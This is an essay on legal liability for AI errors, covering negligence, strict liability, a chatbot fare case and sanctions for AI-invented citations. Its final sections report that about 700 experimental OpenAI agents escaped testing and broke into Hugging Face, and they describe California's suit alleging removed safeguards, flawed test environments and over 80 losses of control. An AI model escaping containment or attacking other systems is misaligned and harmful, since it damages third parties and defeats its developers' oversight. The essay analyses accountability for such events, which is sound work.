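In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly hold someone responsible for an outcome only if that person had enough control over it, which means knowing roughly what would happen and being able to act differently. The maker of an ordinary machine has this control because the machine does what the maker designed it to do. An operator who ignores the instructions takes over the responsibility. But a machine that learns can later behave in ways that neither the maker nor the operator could have predicted, so Matthias concluded that blaming either would be unfair. He didn't expect society to give up such machines, so he thought nobody would be responsible for a growing number of harms.

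One reply is that people can foresee how often a machine will fail without foreseeing each failure. Suppose tests show that a triage tool underrates the urgency of 2% of patients. Its developer can't say which patients these will be, but can expect about 200 among the next 10,000. Whoever accepted this rate, or decided not to measure it, can answer for that decision. Similarly, the law has long required the keeper of a dangerous animal, such as a tiger, to pay for the injuries it causes, even though nobody can predict when it will attack.

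Another reply is that paying for harm doesn't require blame. A court or an insurance scheme can make a developer compensate an injured patient even if everyone at the company was careful. But the patient's family may still not know why the hospital made the patient wait. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divided Matthias's gap into four, one of which concerns public accountability, meaning officials' ability to explain their decisions to the people affected.

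In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame falls on the nearest human, who had little control over the system. This protects the reputation of the system and its makers, so she compares the human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Much of the public discussion blamed the pilots, although automation had left them with little practice at this kind of flying.

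The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 shows how difficult such cases are. An Uber test car that was driving itself hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road, had been looking at a phone. American accident investigators named this as the probable cause, but also criticized Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little about people's known tendency to stop paying attention to automated systems. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

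The driver was careless, so blaming the driver was at least partly fair. But Uber had given one person the task of watching the road for hours while almost nothing happened, and it could have predicted that some drivers would look away. Holding Uber responsible too wouldn't have made the driver any less to blame.

Elish's argument applies less well to most of the lawyers who cited invented cases. Nobody stopped them from looking up the cases, which would have taken minutes. Blaming them may do some good, since people make fewer automation errors when they are accountable for accuracy. Instead of asking who was nearest to the error, it is better to ask whether the person had the time, information and authority to catch it. A programmer with an hour to review one change has all three. If a manager gives the same programmer 40 changes to approve in that hour, the approval mainly gives the company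 someone to blame.

### What negligence law would require

Judges usually decide whether someone should have taken a precaution by asking what a reasonable person would have done. In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), the American judge Learned Hand put this as a comparison of costs. A barge full of flour had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on whether

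B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident and L the size of the loss. He decided that the man should have been aboard during working hours.

Hand's test is close to the rule for when a check pays, if P stands for the chance that the check would have prevented a loss, except that a court counts everyone's losses, not only the checker's. The engineer whose $200 check finds nine in ten errors stopped checking at a 5% error rate because other people bore most of the loss. Under Hand's test, skipping the check at that rate was negligent, because the check would have prevented an average loss of $450. At a 1% error rate, skipping it would be reasonable. A lawyer who skips a $5 lookup will almost always fail the test.

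Hand later admitted that judges can rarely put numbers on these quantities. They may sometimes be able to with AI tools, because a firm can estimate how often a tool is wrong by auditing a sample of its answers. A firm that never audits any answers will struggle to argue that it thought checking was unnecessary.

The firm also might not escape liability by showing that its competitors don't check. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Hand held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to take a precaution. Courts generally defer more to custom in medicine, where they judge doctors largely by what competent colleagues do. If most doctors stopped checking AI diagnoses, the legal standard could fall along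 with the medical one. English law has some protection against this, because judges can reject a medical practice that has no logical basis.

### Negligence or strict liability?

Under strict liability, people must pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. The European directive on defective products applies a version of this rule to manufacturers. To compare the two rules, suppose a client bears the whole $10,000 loss from each of the engineer's errors unless the law makes the engineer pay.

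| Tool's error rate | Rule | Does the engineer check? | Average cost to her | Average loss left with the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No liability | No | $0 | $500 |
| 5% | Negligence | Yes | $200 | $50 |
| 5% | Strict liability | Yes | $250 | $0 |
| 1% | No liability | No | $0 | $100 |
| 1% | Negligence | No | $0 | $100 |
| 1% | Strict liability | No | $100 | $0 |

In this simple case, both rules lead to the same amount of checking, and they differ only in who pays for the remaining errors. Strict liability doesn't make people check everything, because an engineer who has to pay for every error will still skip a check that costs more than it saves.

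Negligence and strict liability create different incentives when the best available check is weak. Suppose the check costs $20 and finds only 40% of errors. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, the check prevents an average of $200 in losses, so it is clearly worth making and an engineer who skips it is negligent. But the client must also show that the check would probably have caught this particular error, and the chance is only 40%. Unless the error was unusually easy to spot, the client loses, so the engineer has no financial reason to check. Under strict liability, the check reduces her average cost from $500 to $320, so she makes it.

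Negligence liability also does little to discourage people from using a tool too much, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 for risky activities in general. Suppose the engineer could do the calculation by hand without errors, but the tool with the 1% error rate saves her $60 of work. She isn't negligent if she uses it unchecked, so she gains $60 each time while her clients lose $100 on average. If she had to pay for the errors, she would work by hand or find a better tool.

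Strict liability also has drawbacks. A developer that pays for every mistake but receives only a small part of the benefit may withdraw a useful tool. If a chatbot prevents $500 of harm per patient by sending people to a doctor earlier, and causes $100 of harm through bad advice, patients are better off with it. But a developer that earns $20 per patient and pays the $100 would shut it down. Clients who know someone else will pay may also stop looking for obvious errors, though courts can reduce a careless claimant's damages.

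### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the cost of accidents on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. He and Jon Hirschoff restated the idea in 1972. A court should ask who was best placed to judge whether a precaution was worthwhile and to act on that judgment, rather than make the judgment itself. That party then pays for the accidents and can decide which ones to prevent. The test suits opaque tools because a judge doesn't need to know a tool's error rate, only who could most easily have found it out.

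Who should check a citation depends on what might be wrong with it. Suppose one citation in 100 refers to a case that doesn't exist. If lawyers look up each citation for $5, they spend $500 for every false one they find. If the developer adds an automatic lookup that costs one cent per citation, it spends $1. So the developer is probably the cheapest avoider of invented cases, even though courts fine lawyers for them. Lawyers are probably better placed to check whether a real case supports the argument, because they know the argument and have to read the important cases anyway.

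The same reasoning applies to a triage tool that underrates patients with asthma. A nurse may see one such patient a week and notice nothing odd, while the developer can test the tool on thousands of records. But if the developer tested the tool only on adults and said so, and a hospital used it on children, the hospital could have avoided the harm more easily than the developer by following the instructions.

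Calabresi's approach is harder to use when several parties each need to take precautions. If the developer pays for all false citations, lawyers have less reason to read their briefs, and if lawyers pay for all of them, the developer has less reason to add the lookup. Lawyers could put some of the pressure back on the developer by refusing to buy tools without a lookup, but only if they can tell which tools are better.

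### An airline and its chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. This was wrong, because the airline didn't give the reduction after the trip. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

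Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. That would have deliberately created Matthias's gap, because a chatbot has no money to pay compensation. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

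The chatbot's answer included a link to a page with the correct policy, so Moffatt could have checked it with one click. The tribunal decided that customers don't have to check one part of a company's website against another. Calabresi's reasoning supports that decision. One click takes little effort, but every passenger would have to check every answer, while the airline knew its own policy and could have corrected the chatbot once for everyone.

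*Moffatt* is a modest precedent because other courts don't have to follow the tribunal and the chatbot may not have used generative AI. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. How it worked didn't matter to the result, because the tribunal needed to know only what the chatbot had told Moffatt and that Moffatt had relied on it.

### Lawyers, their colleagues and their clients

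Several lawyers often work on one brief, so courts also have to divide responsibility among them. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third was local counsel, a lawyer licensed in the state who works with a team from elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors.

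This outcome avoids the unfairness that Elish describes. The local lawyer was the last person who could have stopped the brief, but he had the least time to check it. The judge still found that he had broken the rules, which matters because a complete excuse would encourage teams to send briefs late. Delaware's Chancery Court reasoned similarly when it fined Rollo, who was in charge, rather than the junior colleagues he had asked to check the citations.

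In Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a New York trademark case, someone who couldn't have checked was treated much more harshly. Affable Avenue's lawyer, Steven Feldman, practised alone. In June 2025 he filed a brief that Judge Katherine Polk Failla described in her *Opinion and Order* as "peppered with false citations". He then submitted more false citations, including in his response to the court's order to explain himself. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, one of his defences was that "only" 14 of 60 cases were hallucinations.

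In February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against Feldman's client, Affable, as Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) reported. Affable lost without a decision on whether it had done anything wrong. Law360 added that the judge would set any damages after the case against the other defendants ended. American courts justify such results by saying that clients choose their lawyers. The Supreme Court took this view in Link v. Wabash Railroad (1962), when it upheld the dismissal of an injured man's case because his lawyer had missed a meeting with the judge.

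That reasoning is weak if the aim is to get people to check. Few clients can judge legal research, and most hire a lawyer because they can't do it themselves. Affable could sue Feldman for malpractice, but it would normally have to show that it would have done better with a careful lawyer. This is the but-for causation requirement again, which a client with a weak case will struggle to meet. The default judgment may still be defensible as a last resort, since Failla had already tried orders and threats of sanctions.

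The bar association reported that Failla also told the other side's lawyers to apply for fees, which Feldman would pay himself. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* appears to describe the next step in the same case. The judge ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, and noted that the lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

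Ordering a lawyer who cites invented cases to repay the other side for finding them encourages checking more than a fine of the same size. A fine goes to the court, so the opposing lawyers still have to charge their own client for the work. Suppose it costs $2,000 to check the other side's brief thoroughly, and one brief in 20 contains invented cases. If courts order repayment of only the $2,000 when a lawyer finds some, clients still pay for the 19 checks that found nothing. Repayment therefore doesn't cover the cost of routine checking, but it does remove the cost of pursuing a suspected problem.

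### What contracts leave with the customer

Developers often use contracts to decide who should check. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use required users to evaluate the output's accuracy and limited the company's liability to a user to $100 or what the user had paid in the previous year, whichever was larger. Suppose an improvement costs $5 per report and prevents an error in one report out of 100, and each error costs the user $10,000. The improvement saves users an average of $100 per report but saves a developer with a $100 limit only $1, so the developer will make it only if customers notice it and pay more.

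Such terms are reasonable for a professional who knows the tool's limits and can check its output. They can't take away the rights of people who never agreed to them. If the engineer's faulty calculation injures a passer-by, the passer-by can sue her firm, whatever the firm agreed with the developer.

AI agents can act without waiting for approval, so customers have less chance to check what they do. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase leaves the losses with customers who give an agent their login details, and also blocks agents that use them. American payment rules already allow something similar when a customer gives their login to another person. The bank generally doesn't have to refund transfers that person makes before the customer tells the bank to stop them. It is less clear how these rules apply when the customer gives the login to an AI agent.

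Only the customer can decide to share a password, so the bank's position on that decision makes sense. It makes less sense for the payments that follow, because the customer can't test the agent's software or see a payment before it goes out. The agent's developer can require approval for large payments, and the bank can offer restricted access, such as a login that can read balances but not move money. A customer who loses $5,000 this way will need a claim against the agent's seller. The new European directive won't provide one, because it doesn't cover purely financial loss. For the injuries it does cover, a company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, so it can't tell the victim to claim against the developer instead.

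### Europe's withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to address some of these gaps. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but it would have been easier to show that the fault contributed to the damage. A court could have presumed a causal link between the fault and the AI system's output if the claimant proved that the defendant had broken a duty of care, that this had probably influenced the output, and that the output had caused the damage. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

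The proposal would have done less for clients of careless professionals than its name suggests. In its introductory text, the Commission explained that the proposal didn't need to cover cases where an AI system only gave advice and a person then decided what to do, because the damage could be traced to that person as if no AI had been involved. A client could therefore sue the engineer under ordinary law, but would get no extra help against the developer. That is acceptable if the engineer could have caught the mistake, but otherwise it puts her in the position Elish describes.

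The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify European law. The European Parliament debated AI liability again in October 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members wanted liability rules back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house and said the manufacturer should pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, Europe's main law on AI safety, already provides a full rulebook.

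The charger is a poor example, because the directive on defective products already makes software companies pay for injuries and damaged homes. Van Sparrentak's stronger point is that liability should also cover testing and development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models that OpenAI hadn't put on the market, and the victim was a company, so the product rules wouldn't have helped it.

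Kokalari's argument depends on whether liability is meant to prevent harm or to compensate people for it. The AI Act lets regulators demand information from developers and fine them, which may prevent harm, but the fines don't compensate anyone. Prevention is also uncertain. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, explains that the Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only in August 2026. He also names Axel Voss, a centre-right German MEP, among those who see gaps in the law, so the dispute doesn't strictly follow party lines. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, maintains that the AI Act is enough.

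According to Stanciuc, even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Such a narrow rule would be easier to agree on than the old directive, but it wouldn't help a client who received an unreliable report.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under existing law over the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the popular story of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were skilled at hacking and behaved unpredictably. It also alleges that the company removed safeguards while testing them, used a test environment with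 exploitable flaws, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

Matthias thought that makers couldn't be responsible for machines they couldn't predict, but California argues that OpenAI should have contained the agents because it couldn't predict them. The state needs evidence of what people at OpenAI knew and did, such as e-mails, test results and monitoring records, which courts know how to deal with. It doesn't need to explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face or which part of the model was at fault.

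After an attack, though, it can be too easy to conclude that it was foreseeable, because earlier warnings look clearer than they did among hundreds of false alarms. The number of earlier incidents will therefore matter. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents in testing more than 80 times but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If many of these came before July, OpenAI had plenty of warning. Later incidents may support the claim that it misled the public, but they can't show what it knew before the attack.

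The Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports a reply from OpenAI's spokesperson that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but as a defence it resembles the tug owners' argument that hardly anyone had radios. It could even help California, because if every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI could foresee it. The company has since introduced more isolated test environments and more monitoring. Courts generally don't treat later improvements as proof of earlier carelessness, since that would discourage companies from making them.

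California sued for unfair competition, which includes misleading the public, and for public nuisance, an old legal idea that covers interference with rights the whole community shares. It did not sue for negligence. Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT is broader and includes negligence and strict liability claims, as PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports. Nuisance is the less predictable part of California's case. California courts have used it to make paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to opioid sales and threw out a $465 million judgment.

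California wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, restitution, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total at most $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. They could be far larger if the court counted each misleading statement to a consumer as a separate violation.

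*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), a press release from California's attorney general, argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Calabresi would probably agree, since OpenAI could isolate one test environment far more cheaply than every other company could prepare for an attack from it. But penalties go to the government, so Hugging Face may have to sue separately to recover its own losses. It would have little trouble proving causation, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its models broke in.
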